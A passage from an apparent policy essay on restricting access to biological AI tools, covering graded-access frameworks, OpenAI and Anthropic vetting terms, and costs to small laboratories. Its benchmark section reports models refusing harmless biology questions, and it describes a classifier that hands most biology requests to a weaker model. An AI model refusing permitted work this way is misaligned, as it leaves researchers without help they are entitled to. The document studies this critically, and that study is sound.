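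Kapoor and Narayanan would focus defenses on the physical bottlenecks in making biological weapons. They want better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with the help of AI. These measures would also work against an attacker who never used AI.

Resilience therefore still involves some restrictions. Synthesis screening is one, and it can delay a small laboratory just as a model's filters can. Kapoor and Narayanan differ from supporters of vetting mainly in which step they would restrict. They also accept that limits on advanced models might help in the short run.

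Their plan is hard to carry out because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, and they acknowledge that the US government is bad at this. A government can restrict a few AI companies much faster than it can fit air filters in every school. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restriction is tempting because it is easy, even if it protects people less well.

### Power over essential tools

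Whoever controls an essential tool can set the terms on which others work. Google DeepMind gives out AlphaFold 3's parameters at its "sole discretion", while its sister company Isomorphic has full access and commercial rights. According to Understanding AI, large drug companies helped pay for OpenFold because they did not want to depend on Google. Independent scientists have less money and fewer alternatives, so they have more reason to worry. Buterin similarly argues that the owner of a closed medical technology can charge people for access or block them altogether, as reported in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin says blockchain privacy is critical to humanity’s future*.

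Governments also gain power when they decide who may use or publish a technology. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that American officials once restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later government decisions removed those limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that licences for AI models would be harder to remove, because each new dual-use technology would bring another demand for control. The precedent is imperfect because encryption software, unlike biotechnology, can't be used to start an epidemic.

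Concentrated power can also increase biological risk. Buterin writes that "the center is often itself the source of risk" and expects governments to exempt their armed forces from any safety rules they pass. He also considers it possible that government-funded virus research started the COVID-19 pandemic, a claim that remains disputed. A government that controls both the laboratories and the news about them can hide an accident or delay a warning that other countries need.

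Developers still have power after they release their tools openly. The developers of Boltz have formed a company that promises to keep its models open, but Understanding AI expects financial incentives to work against that. However, nobody can take back the copies that people already have. This worries supporters of restriction, but it also lets a small laboratory plan years of work around an open model without fear of losing access.

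Someone could accept that vetting makes an epidemic less likely and still oppose it because it gives a few companies or officials too much power over what others may study. Better evidence about biological risk would not settle this disagreement, which is partly about how much safety is worth giving up for freedom.

### Attackers gain too

The main objection to broad access is that attackers get the same tools and can act sooner. Harvard's Belfer Center says the most immediate misuse risk is that these tools help inexperienced attackers.

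Defenders, by contrast, have to get a product to millions of people. Moderna designed its vaccine within hours, but American regulators did not authorise the first COVID-19 vaccine, made by Pfizer, until almost 11 months after the genome was released. Another four months passed before all American adults could have one. For some viruses, a vaccine may never arrive. Scientists have worked on one for HIV for over four decades without success. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a new technology.

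Supporters of broad access reply that trials, approval and manufacturing, rather than design, took up most of those months, and that restricting AI models would shorten none of these steps. Elton and Estep cite an estimate by the economist Maxwell Tabarrok that authorising Pfizer's vaccine four months earlier would have saved 130,000 to 350,000 lives, though regulators would have had less evidence that it was safe and effective.

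Better tools could help more where a suitable drug already exists, because doctors could start using it within days. For example, doctors came to use baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, against COVID-19. Even then, there has to be enough of the drug. When the pandemic began, the world had only 5,000 doses of remdesivir, an antiviral that companies had already tested against Ebola. Air filters and masks can protect people without a new drug, and they can be in place before an outbreak starts.

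Attackers also face delays, since they still have to obtain materials and produce a working pathogen. But they need to succeed only once, while defences have to be ready everywhere. The reply is convincing about why vaccines are slow, but it does not show that better defences will arrive before a capable attacker. Buterin accepts that spreading powerful tools is not enough by itself. He expects a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking power as everyone's protector and never giving it up, for as long as attack remains easier than defence.

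## The case for graded access, and how it works in 2026

Supporters of graded access hope to avoid choosing between control by a few gatekeepers and full openness. If most biological AI tools pose little risk, as Halstead thinks, developers can leave those open to everyone and check people only before they use the few dangerous ones.

Graded access could turn away fewer honest users than checking everyone. In an invented example, 100,000 people use biological AI tools, and one of them wants to cause an epidemic. A check on users has a 90% chance of stopping this person but wrongly turns away 5% of honest users. If every tool required the check, about 5,000 honest people would lose access. If only one dangerous tool required it, and 1,000 people wanted that tool, about 50 honest people would lose access to it, and the check would be just as likely to stop the attacker. This works only if the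 attacker needs the dangerous tool and somebody can identify it.

### Four levels of risk

In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, published a plan for such a system. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort the tools into four levels of risk. A developer starts from a list of ways someone could misuse each kind of tool and considers how much its own tool would help. The level then goes up if the model learned from new experimental data, can produce working designs very different from anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism.

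| Risk level | Example | Who may download the whole model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on sequences from many forms of life, without experimental tests of its results | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it escapes patients' immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
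| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason |

The gene therapy example shows how fine these distinctions can be. Some patients' immune systems attack the virus that carries the therapy, so a model that gets around this could help them. The same ability would be alarming in a model of a dangerous virus. Carter and Butchello give the gene therapy model as an example of medium risk and note that it is unlikely to work for other viruses.

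The rules are stricter for downloading a model than for using a hosted version, because a hosted version gives the user only answers. A model consists of code, training data and weights, which are the numbers that training produces. The code alone lets other scientists judge the method. With the code and the data, someone with enough computing power can train an equally good model. Someone who has the code and the weights has the finished model and can change it, share it or remove its safeguards. Hosted tools therefore require the same checks as downloaded tools one level lower, so a hosted tool at level 3 is treated like a downloaded tool at level 2.

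To count as an identifiable, legitimate user, a person needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a proper interest in the tools. A university email address would be enough, and membership of a relevant group might be too. If access also requires a reason, the user must give stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or a government document, and show some connection to science, such as publications, conference talks or an employer in the field. They should also take a course on preventing misuse, if one exists. For a specific project, the developer would look at grant documents or ask someone else at the institution about the plans. Even these checks are less strict than those of many DNA suppliers, which often require a biosafety officer's signature before filling a risky order.

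The licence on downloaded copies would allow level 2 users to share the model only with people who would pass the same check, and would forbid any sharing at levels 3 and 4. But an attacker would ignore the licence. Carter and Butchello suggest that developers of the riskiest tools might keep the weights on protected computers from which nobody can export them.

It is less clear who would set the levels. A full assessment requires knowledge of how people develop biological weapons, what holds them back and who might try. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers have neither this expertise nor the money to hire it, so they offer their list as a substitute. A developer that grades its own tool also has a reason to be lenient, because most journals and many funders expect scientists to publish tools openly. Developers can't take back a tool they graded too low, and grading it too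 high makes honest users fill in unnecessary forms. Some general models that anyone can download today would probably fall into level 2 and require registration.

### Why hosting can widen access

Carter and Butchello argue that hosting a model can let more people use it than releasing its weights, although supporters of broad access tend to treat hosting as a restriction. A biologist who can't program and has no powerful computer gets little from a file of model weights, but a hosted version can supply the computing power and a simple web page. Several of the experts they interviewed pointed to Galaxy, a web platform where biologists run analysis programs without installing them. Some hosted models also let users adapt them to a particular problem by adding their own data.

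The host can monitor the tool for an unusual number or pattern of requests, flag a request that involves a high-risk pathogen, and ask heavy users for more information about themselves. Carter and Butchello admit that many of these methods are still underdeveloped.

Hosting helps people who want answers from a model much more than people who want to test or rebuild it, as the critics of the AlphaFold 3 website found. Carter and Butchello therefore want developers to accept peer review, replication and further development as good reasons for full access wherever possible. Hosting may matter less for ease of use now that a general-purpose model can run open programs for its user, as Anthropic's binder experiment showed, but it still helps anyone who can't afford the computers.

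Those computers cost money, and so do the staff who check the users. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello about hosting charges and lawyers' fees. Academic groups often lose the person who maintains a tool when a contract ends. Shared platforms could spread the cost over many tools, but users would have to trust whoever ran them, and scientists abroad might find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government. One interviewee warned that some scientists may not want to give their names, for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

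Carter and Butchello's most important admission for independent scientists is that measures of legitimacy are "often biased toward users at well-resourced, established institutions". This bias works against new, poor and unusual organisations, particularly in the Global South. Their interviewees recommended flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and having a person read each application instead of using an automatic check.

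These remedies would help, but they take staff time, which small developers lack. Checking an email address for a university's name takes almost no time, so an overworked developer will be tempted to stop there. An independent scientist could meet the written rules and still lose access because nobody had time to read the explanation.

### Grading data instead of tools

Another proposal would restrict the data that make a biological model dangerous. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that many people can now write code and rent computing power, while good experimental data on pathogens remain expensive and difficult to produce. The developers of two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain virus data out of training, and both models did poorly on tasks involving such viruses. Training Evo 2 further on the missing kind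 of data improved its predictions.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4. Almost all biological data would be at level 0 and unrestricted. Level 1 covers sequences and protein structures from viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Level 2 covers data on what certain animal viruses can do, such as which species they can infect. Level 3 adds data on how human viruses spread, cause disease and resist treatment. Level 4 covers data on altered viruses that spread more easily, do more harm or evade immunity better than the known natural ones.

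The controls get stricter at each level. At level 1, the data provider would log each use, limit how much data one person can take and look for suspicious patterns. At level 2, users would also need an accredited identity and a physical security key. At level 3, users would need approval for their intended use, and they would work in a trusted research environment, a sealed computer system that holds the data. Researchers send their programs in, and only results that pass a check can leave. Users of level 4 data would face advance screening and facial recognition.

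Medical researchers already work this way with private health records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than most health studies, so the environments would need special clusters or help from a big cloud company.

This proposal could benefit supporters of open models. If the most dangerous data are controlled, developers can release a general biological model with less worry about what others might add to it. Restricting a small amount of data could thus replace restrictions on many tools.

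The rules would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data does a lot of good then. Such an exemption would probably have protected Zhang Yongzhen's release of the coronavirus genome, but only if some authority had first declared the outbreak significant in early January 2020, when Zhang's team had to get around delay by the authorities.

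Bloomfield and colleagues pay more attention than most to wrong or slow decisions by gatekeepers. Their cautionary example is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, whose committees decide who may see certain human genetic data. The committees can take months, scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues want clear written rules from an independent board, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to a neutral body. They also want the US Congress to fund a shared research environment so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

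The proposal also has a scientific gap, because it assumes that a model needs experimental data on a virus's behaviour to predict that behaviour well. Some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and if these predictions keep improving, restricting the experimental data will achieve much less. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary and say they would need to revise them in that case. They also expect the system to last only if all countries with significant biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

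### OpenAI's conditions

AI companies already run access programmes, which differ a good deal from the proposals. OpenAI has several for biology. Access to GPT-Rosalind requires a separate application. Organisations that want to use OpenAI's ordinary models for biology can fill in the form *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. A help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, describes a less restricted service for "select institutions" that already have a service agreement and apply through their account representative. They get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still refuse anything related to weapons. On the same page, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing useful work.

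On the application form for ordinary models, OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the organisation's mission, and OpenAI can request more documents at any time. Approved work can include vaccine development, genomics, public health and supervised teaching.

Some of the conditions deal with trusted people who turn out to be dangerous. The customer has to warrant that it has rules on misconduct, channels for reporting it, and basic controls on insiders. OpenAI's examples of such controls include regularly reviewing who has access, dividing sensitive duties between people, and checking backgrounds where appropriate. The customer must also name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. If it suspects misuse or a break-in, it has to notify OpenAI within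 24 hours.

The customer also agrees to indemnify OpenAI if someone uses the approved login in breach of the terms and OpenAI has to pay damages to a third party. The customer must then cover the cost, including reasonable lawyers' fees. A government body that can't legally make such a promise is exempt. The indemnity resembles Esvelt's idea of making institutions liable for misuse, but without the compulsory insurance or the cap on cover.

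OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety or for its business, and it can change the terms by posting a new version. The terms set no deadline for OpenAI's decisions and include no right of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues consider deadlines and appeals essential when a government controls data. A private company has more freedom than a government to choose its customers, but an unexplained refusal from either does the same harm to a laboratory that has planned two years of work around the model.

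These conditions go beyond the strictest checks that Carter and Butchello propose for a hosted tool. Their framework would let a person use a hosted level 4 tool after proving their identity, showing a link to science and giving a reason. It does not require an insider-threat lead or an indemnity at any level. But it covers specialised biological tools, and OpenAI may have grounds to be stricter with a general-purpose model that can also guide a beginner through each step.

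### Anthropic's two versions

Anthropic grades access through Fable and Mythos. Fable answers elementary biology and medical questions but passes questions about life-science research and development to Opus. Mythos answers the research and development questions under safeguards meant for professional research, and Anthropic keeps all its other safeguards in place.

Anthropic also grades the danger of the model itself. According to the trade publication R&D World, the CB-1 category covers models that might make it easier for someone with a basic technical background to produce biological or chemical weapons, while CB-2 covers models that could replace human experts in creating new or heavily modified threats. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in several ways, including an exercise that paired biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. It concluded that Mythos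 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor but still short of CB-2, so it kept the same restrictions on research biology. Anthropic assessed its own product, though it brought in outside researchers for some of the safety tests.

Life scientists get access to Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic built with the US government and announced in September 2026. R&D World reported that organisations could at first join only by invitation. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. The government therefore had some influence over how fast the programme grew, but Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether officials also judge individual applicants.

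By November, researchers could apply, but it remains unclear whether they can do so as individuals, without an employer. In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as a model for "vetted individuals and organizations". On its page for Mythos 5.2, it says the model is available to "vetted organizations" in one place and to "vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists" in another.

Users of Mythos also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days to look for misuse. It is introducing automatic monitoring of records that customers store themselves, which should help companies that worry about unpublished research. Until that system is available, some cybersecurity customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would keep no data can keep that agreement. Anthropic does not offer this exception to life scientists.

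### Three applicants

Three hypothetical users, all honest, illustrate the effect of these rules: a virologist at a large American university, a two-person company that designs enzymes for diagnostic tests, and a retired biochemist who works evenings in a community laboratory and has no other affiliation.

The virologist has a university address, publications, a grant and a biosafety committee, which are enough to meet even the strictest level of Carter and Butchello's framework. But the virologist can't accept OpenAI's terms without the university's involvement. Someone with authority has to sign for the university, its lawyers have to consider the indemnity, and an office has to take responsibility for insider threats. This could take a while, although a large university probably has most of the staff for it already. Anthropic's programme suits the virologist too, now that researchers can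 apply.

University affiliation also saves money. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 scientists a year of Claude, with standard seats free and larger ones at $15 a month. Anthropic's *Team plan for scientists terms* restrict the offer to lead researchers or their equivalents at accredited universities and non-profit research institutes. Of the three applicants, only the virologist qualifies.

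The enzyme company has a name, a website and two founders who can sign a contract quickly. It should qualify for most of Carter and Butchello's levels, since its business gives it a clear reason to use the tools. At the highest level, a developer might ask to speak to someone else who knows the project, and the only such person would be the other founder.

OpenAI's insider controls make little sense for a two-person company. One founder would have to watch the other, and an anonymous complaints system is useless when only one person could have complained. The founders could say they have these controls anyway, but a false statement would be a serious breach of contract. The form therefore puts scrupulous small companies at a disadvantage to careless ones. The indemnity also works badly, because a claim that a university could pay would bankrupt this company, and OpenAI would then recover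 very little.

Anthropic's invitation-only period probably favoured organisations that the company or the government had heard of. The founders can apply now, but must decide whether they are comfortable with Anthropic holding a month of their unpublished designs.

Despite decades of experience, the biochemist fails OpenAI's first test because they have no organisational affiliation. They also have no service agreement that would lead to the special programme. Anthropic may or may not consider their application. Until it does, they can use any open biological tool and Fable, which will pass many research questions to Opus.

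Carter and Butchello's framework would give the biochemist much more access than OpenAI's current terms, which exclude unaffiliated scientists. It requires no checks for hosted tools at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, the community laboratory could count as a relevant group, and old publications might qualify the biochemist for a hosted level 4 tool. Only downloading a level 4 model would be difficult, because the checks on projects rely on grants and institutions.

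The biochemist could register a company and apply again. That might satisfy the affiliation rule without making anyone safer, since the same person would be doing the same work. A patient attacker could also register a company. OpenAI would presumably notice that some companies look empty, but it would then have to judge the people behind them, and it could do that for applicants who have no company.

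### How to verify someone without an institution

No single check can fully replace an institution in these systems, because an institution confirms who somebody is, suggests that colleagues will notice strange behaviour, and gives the AI company someone to sue.

An identity check is the easiest part, and Anthropic already has a way to do it for individuals. Since July 2026, the company may ask people with personal accounts for a government document and biometric data, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. A confirmed identity makes it harder to return under another name after a ban, and it gives investigators an initial lead. But it can't reveal what the person intends to do, and a first-time attacker has no record to find, so Bruce Ivins would have passed.

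If a scientist has no university colleague for a developer to call, references could serve instead. Two established scientists who have worked with the biochemist know more about that person's character than a developer could learn from an email domain. Carter and Butchello interviewed a small foundation that had felt no need for formal checks because it had worked mainly with people it already knew. But an organization can know only so many people, and a talented newcomer may know nobody with a suitable title. References are also more credible if the referee has something to lose, such as their own access.

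Training does much more to prevent mistakes than deliberate misuse, because an attacker can take a course and pass it too. But it can teach a well-meaning user which results to keep private and whom to ask before publishing them. That might reduce the errors behind the unilateralist's curse, especially if it persuades people to consult others.

Reviewers can also assess whether a project needs the tool. Anthropic does something similar in its AI for Science programme, which gives selected researchers free credits to use Claude. Applications go through a biosecurity assessment as well as a scientific evaluation. Project review suits independent scientists because a good plan can qualify without the backing of a prestigious institution. However, it takes experts' time and requires applicants to show unpublished ideas to an AI company. An attacker could also submit a plausible plan and then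 do something else, so review is more effective if someone later compares the user's requests with the plan.

A host can make that comparison. It could allow the biochemist a small number of requests at first, check whether they fit the project, and raise the limit after a few months. Bloomfield and colleagues propose both usage limits and automatic searches for unusual behaviour in their system for data. For people without institutions, a record of use would partly replace a reputation. The method fails if one answer is enough to cause harm, and it doesn't work for a model that the person has downloaded.

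Community laboratories could provide the colleagues that independent scientists lack. Carter and Butchello suggest that membership or sponsorship within a scientific community could help show that a person is legitimate, and think this may suit the riskier tools best. A laboratory manager who sees the biochemist at the bench every week knows what they are working on and may notice if something changes. The laboratory could hold the account, set rules for its use and vouch for particular members.

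Under OpenAI's current terms, that manager would also have to report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and the laboratory would have to accept an indemnity for what its members type at home. Few volunteer boards would agree to those terms, but an association of many community laboratories might be able to meet them with one paid security lead and a shared insurance policy, if it could find an insurer. On its form, OpenAI already mentions people who apply on behalf of "proposed users" but does not specify whether those users must be employees.

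## What restriction costs small laboratories and independent scientists

The virologist, the enzyme company and the retired biochemist would lose different things under these rules. Restriction can mean refused work, weaker answers, delay, paperwork, less privacy and dependence on a supplier. Arguments about restriction tend to focus on refusals, which are the easiest to count.

### Six kinds of cost

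If a model refuses a question, the scientist may lose only an hour finding the answer in a textbook. The loss is much larger if no other source can replace the model, or if the refusal leads the scientist to drop the project. The loss is harder to notice when the scientist gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Fable's users can see that Opus has taken over, but they don't know what Fable would have told them, and someone who works alone may have no colleague to suggest a better experiment.

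Delays do the most harm to people with short-term funding. A two-month wait for approval is an annoyance in a five-year research programme, but it uses up a third of a six-month grant. People with a single idea have the most to lose from weak privacy. A start-up that lets an AI company store its questions may expose its only idea, while a large drug company exposes a few of its many projects.

A scientist who builds a project around a hosted model also depends on the company that runs it. Fable 5 was unavailable for a time in 2026, and export controls cut off Mythos 5's customers. A university can keep contracts with several suppliers and pay a programmer to move the work between them, but a community laboratory would probably have to wait for access to return.

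The paperwork is mostly a fixed cost, meaning that it hardly depends on how many people will use the tool. Say that joining an access programme takes $20,000 a year in staff time, legal advice and insurance. An institute with 200 scientists pays $100 for each of them, and a two-person company pays $10,000 for each. If the tool is worth $2,000 a year to every scientist who uses it, the programme is a bargain for the institute and a waste of money for any organisation with fewer than ten scientists. In general, joining pays only if

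*n* × *v* > *F*

where *n* is the number of scientists, *v* is the tool's yearly value to each one and *F* is the fixed cost. The figures here are invented, but any fixed cost creates a minimum size of this kind. Organisations below it don't apply at all, so a company that counts only the applications it turns down will never notice them.

AI can also reduce the time spent on paperwork. The drug company Enveda had Claude check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. The time people spent on the review fell from over 25 hours to under three, and Claude took four hours to draft a regulatory document that would normally take about three months. A two-person company could draft its security policy the same way, but it would still lack the third person needed for a serious check on insiders.

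### Fable 5's handovers

Anthropic said it launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to Opus 5 because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Programmers and lawyers therefore got the new model sooner, and the restriction mostly affected biologists.

The filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks whether a request or an answer falls within restricted biology. Anthropic gives it a safety margin, so it blocks some requests that resemble dual-use ones but are very likely harmless. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it on new examples. Anthropic measured the 85% drop in handovers in its own tests.

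The gains Anthropic describes went mainly to students, doctors and patients reading their test results. Molecular design stayed restricted, as did virology and toxicology, and the company said that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

An 85% overall reduction could include almost no improvement for some users. For example, 1,000 handovers before the update might have included 900 from patients and students and 100 from working biologists. If the update removed 840 of the first group's handovers but only ten of the biologists', the total would fall by 85%, while the biologists' handovers would fall by only 10%. Anthropic did not break down the overall figure by type of user, so the real split could be better or worse than this.

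How much a biologist loses by getting Opus 5 instead of Fable depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an analytical chemistry experiment in which Opus 5, a generally available model, helped with the routine, slow parts of research. It also reports that Claude designed protein binders as well as or better than leading human experts. Molecular design is one of the subjects Fable passes to Opus 5, so the filter applies to some of the most valuable work.

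But most people couldn't have afforded to repeat that experiment anyway. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) says that the company let Claude spend up to $10,000 on rented computing for each target, more than the vast majority of protein designers could afford. Anthropic then used an internal research model to speed up more than 30 open biology models, about fourfold on average, and released the improved code to everyone. If computing costs fell in proportion, the $10,000 limit would drop to about $2,500. Outsiders can use the faster code even though they can't use the internal model. For a poor laboratory, this may help more than a looser filter on a model it could barely afford to run.

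### Testing models for over-refusal

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is an outside test of how often 52 models from ten developers refuse harmless biology questions. The researchers work at SecureBio, which wants to keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate over-refusal.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions by hand. The researchers think models should refuse to answer 249 of them for all general users, because they concern a narrow range of subjects that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Another 149 concern dual-use biomedical research, and the researchers would reserve answers to these for verified scientists. The other 144 are harmless, and models should always answer them. The specialists deliberately wrote many of the harmless questions to be close to the restricted subjects, such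 as basic ones about virology or biosafety.

The researchers asked every model each question ten times, without tools or follow-up questions. A panel of three AI models judged by majority vote whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. A reply that did still counted as an answer even if it was full of warnings.

The models that refused dangerous questions most often also refused harmless ones most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the catastrophe and dual-use questions but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had similar rates. Most of the 52 models answered over 98% of the harmless questions, but many of these also answered most of the dangerous ones.

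Strict models can refuse fewer harmless questions than this. The other heavily safeguarded Claude models refused over 90% of the restricted questions and answered between 86% and 89% of the harmless ones, with roughly half as many over-refusals. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of restricted questions to refusing 73.5%, and its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. That is encouraging, but Gemini still refused far fewer restricted questions than the strictest Claude models, and the last few dangerous questions may be the hardest to block without also blocking harmless ones.

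The questions that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrongly refused were mostly close to ones they should refuse. Someone working on vaccines would ask such questions much more often than a schoolteacher would, so the 24% over-refusal rate on these questions overestimates how often the general public would be wrongly refused, and perhaps underestimates it for a virologist.

BioTIER also leaves out what may be the largest loss for an independent scientist, which is answers to dual-use questions. The researchers tested the models as an ordinary member of the public would use them, so they scored a refused dual-use question as a success. But Marshall and colleagues also think legitimate scientists should get answers to these questions. A qualified virologist who cannot get verified is refused them, and the over-refusal figures don't include those refusals. The benchmark also tests single questions, so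 it doesn't measure how Fable's handovers can interrupt a long piece of work.

### Why most blocked users are innocent

A filter far more accurate than these would still block mostly innocent people, because attackers are so rare. If ten of a million users are malicious, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else will stop nine malicious users and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people it blocks would be malicious, so a company that treated every block as proof of bad intent and closed the account would nearly always be wrong.

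The filter might still be worth having. If each of the nine had one chance in 100,000 of causing an epidemic that killed a million people, stopping them would save 90 lives on average. That is a large benefit if 10,000 people each lose only an afternoon, but the filter may do more harm than good if many of them lose a line of medical research, which could also have saved lives.

The mistakes won't fall evenly on all users either. If 20,000 of the million are biologists and the filter looks for biology, nearly all the wrongful blocks may fall on them. The filter would then block about half the biologists, and the company could truthfully report an error rate of 1%. If the 1% rate applies to each question instead of each user, someone who asks 100 harmless questions has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming the errors are independent.

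A quick appeals process would reduce the damage. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of the 10,000 legitimate users, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about a year for three full-time staff, which a leading AI company could easily afford. Appeals would also give the malicious users a second chance to persuade reviewers to give them access, so reviewers would have to ask for evidence that is harder to fake than a good explanation.

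### American pathogen research after 2001

AI companies began restricting the use of their models for biology too recently for the long-run effects to be known, but governments have restricted access to pathogens for decades. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, the US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and, in 2002, a law on preparing for bioterrorism. These laws required laboratories holding select agents, a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, to register, secure their stocks and put staff through background checks. Some feared that scientists would leave the field and that the remaining work would become concentrated in a few large institutions.

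Dias and colleagues (2010) looked for these effects in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*. They compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus published before and after the laws. They counted papers, authors and newcomers, and used joint authorship to identify which organisations collaborated. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent, for comparison.

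The field had more papers, authors and collaborating organisations after 2002, and no small group of gatekeepers took it over. However, authors came and went faster than before, which didn't happen in *Klebsiella* research. The most striking change was that each paper took roughly two to five times as much American research funding as before.

Regulation may have caused only part of this increase in cost per paper, because federal spending on biodefence also rose steeply after the anthrax letters. Extra funding often brings diminishing returns, some of it pays for buildings and vaccine development instead of papers, and new teams need years before they publish. These effects would have raised the cost per paper even under the old rules. The comparison with *Klebsiella* can't separate the effects of regulation from those of funding, because that field had neither the new rules nor the same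 steep increase in funding.

The boom also makes the study a poor guide to what an independent scientist can expect. American pathogen research could comply with expensive rules because government grants to universities and institutes paid for it. A community laboratory that has to meet an AI company's conditions gets no such grant. A count of papers also can't explain why anyone left. If a small laboratory destroyed its cultures because it couldn't afford the locks, the count would show only that a few people stopped publishing.

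The study is still evidence against the simplest prediction that strict rules always concentrate a field in fewer organisations. The number of organisations can grow under strict rules if there is enough funding.

### British community laboratories

Community laboratories in Britain have declined since the 2010s, and regulation is an obvious possible cause. Before anyone there genetically modifies even a harmless bacterium, they must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, of the premises, write a risk assessment and get expert advice on it. In the US, the equivalent national rules mainly apply to institutions that take federal research money, so a community laboratory without such funding can often do the same experiment without notifying a national regulator.

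Regulation alone can't explain why Britain's community laboratories declined, because they appeared and grew under rules of this kind. Britain has regulated genetic modification since the 1970s, long before the first of these laboratories opened. Rising rents, tired volunteers and the end of short grants could all have closed them, as they could any shared workshop.

Regulation may still have made the British laboratories more fragile. A group that spends its first year on safety paperwork recruits fewer members and has less money saved if its rent rises. Researchers could ask the organisers why they closed, but a better test would compare the British laboratories with American ones founded at about the same time and with British community workshops that do no biology. If the workshops closed at the same rate, regulation of biology was probably not the main cause. Without such a comparison,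 the decline is weak evidence for either side.

### Free seats, and who gets them

AI companies ease some of these burdens with free or cheap access. Under Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), the head of a qualifying laboratory can register up to 25 members, including students. The low price lasts 12 months, after which the plan renews at the price in effect at that time. It covers only the seats, so laboratories pay the normal rate for usage beyond their allowance. Anthropic excludes all for-profit companies, however small, and decides at its sole discretion who qualifies. It can end the offer at any time, although enrolled laboratories generally keep the low price for the rest of their year.

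Anthropic's research credits are open to more people. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, any researcher, including the retired biochemist, can apply to the company's AI for Science programme for up to $50,000 per project. Anthropic also announced a protein design competition with the company Adaptyv Bio, with up to $1 million in credits and laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs. The tests may be the most valuable part of the prize for anyone without a laboratory.

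None of this gives biologists the answers that the filters withhold. When Anthropic announced the free seats, it told researchers in biology and chemistry that they would remain limited to Opus-class models for the time being, so a free seat only saves them money on the weaker models. The free seats also go to universities and non-profit institutes, which usually find it easier to get verified for the stronger models. Small companies and unaffiliated scientists can therefore miss out on both the free seats and the stronger models.

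### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published the figures needed to determine how much small laboratories lose. AI companies could report how many organisations of each size apply for access, how many they approve and how long they take to decide. Anthropic could compare what biologists achieve with Mythos and with Opus on the same projects. Scientists who gave up on a project or never applied are harder to count, but a survey of community laboratories and small companies would be a start.

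OpenAI decided to give out its first free seats by lottery, which may have unintentionally created a good experiment. Because chance alone decides who wins, someone could compare the winners' and losers' papers and finished projects a year or two later. Any large difference would probably be due to the free access. Some losers will have bought a subscription or used another company's model, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

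That comparison would measure the value of a free subscription to academics, not the value of unrestricted biology answers to a small laboratory. To measure the latter, Anthropic could verify more small laboratories than it has places for and admit some of them to Mythos at random. Even a very good study of this kind would measure only what laboratories lose through restriction, not the attacks it prevents, because an attack that a filter prevented leaves no record.

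### Gatekeepers that also develop drugs

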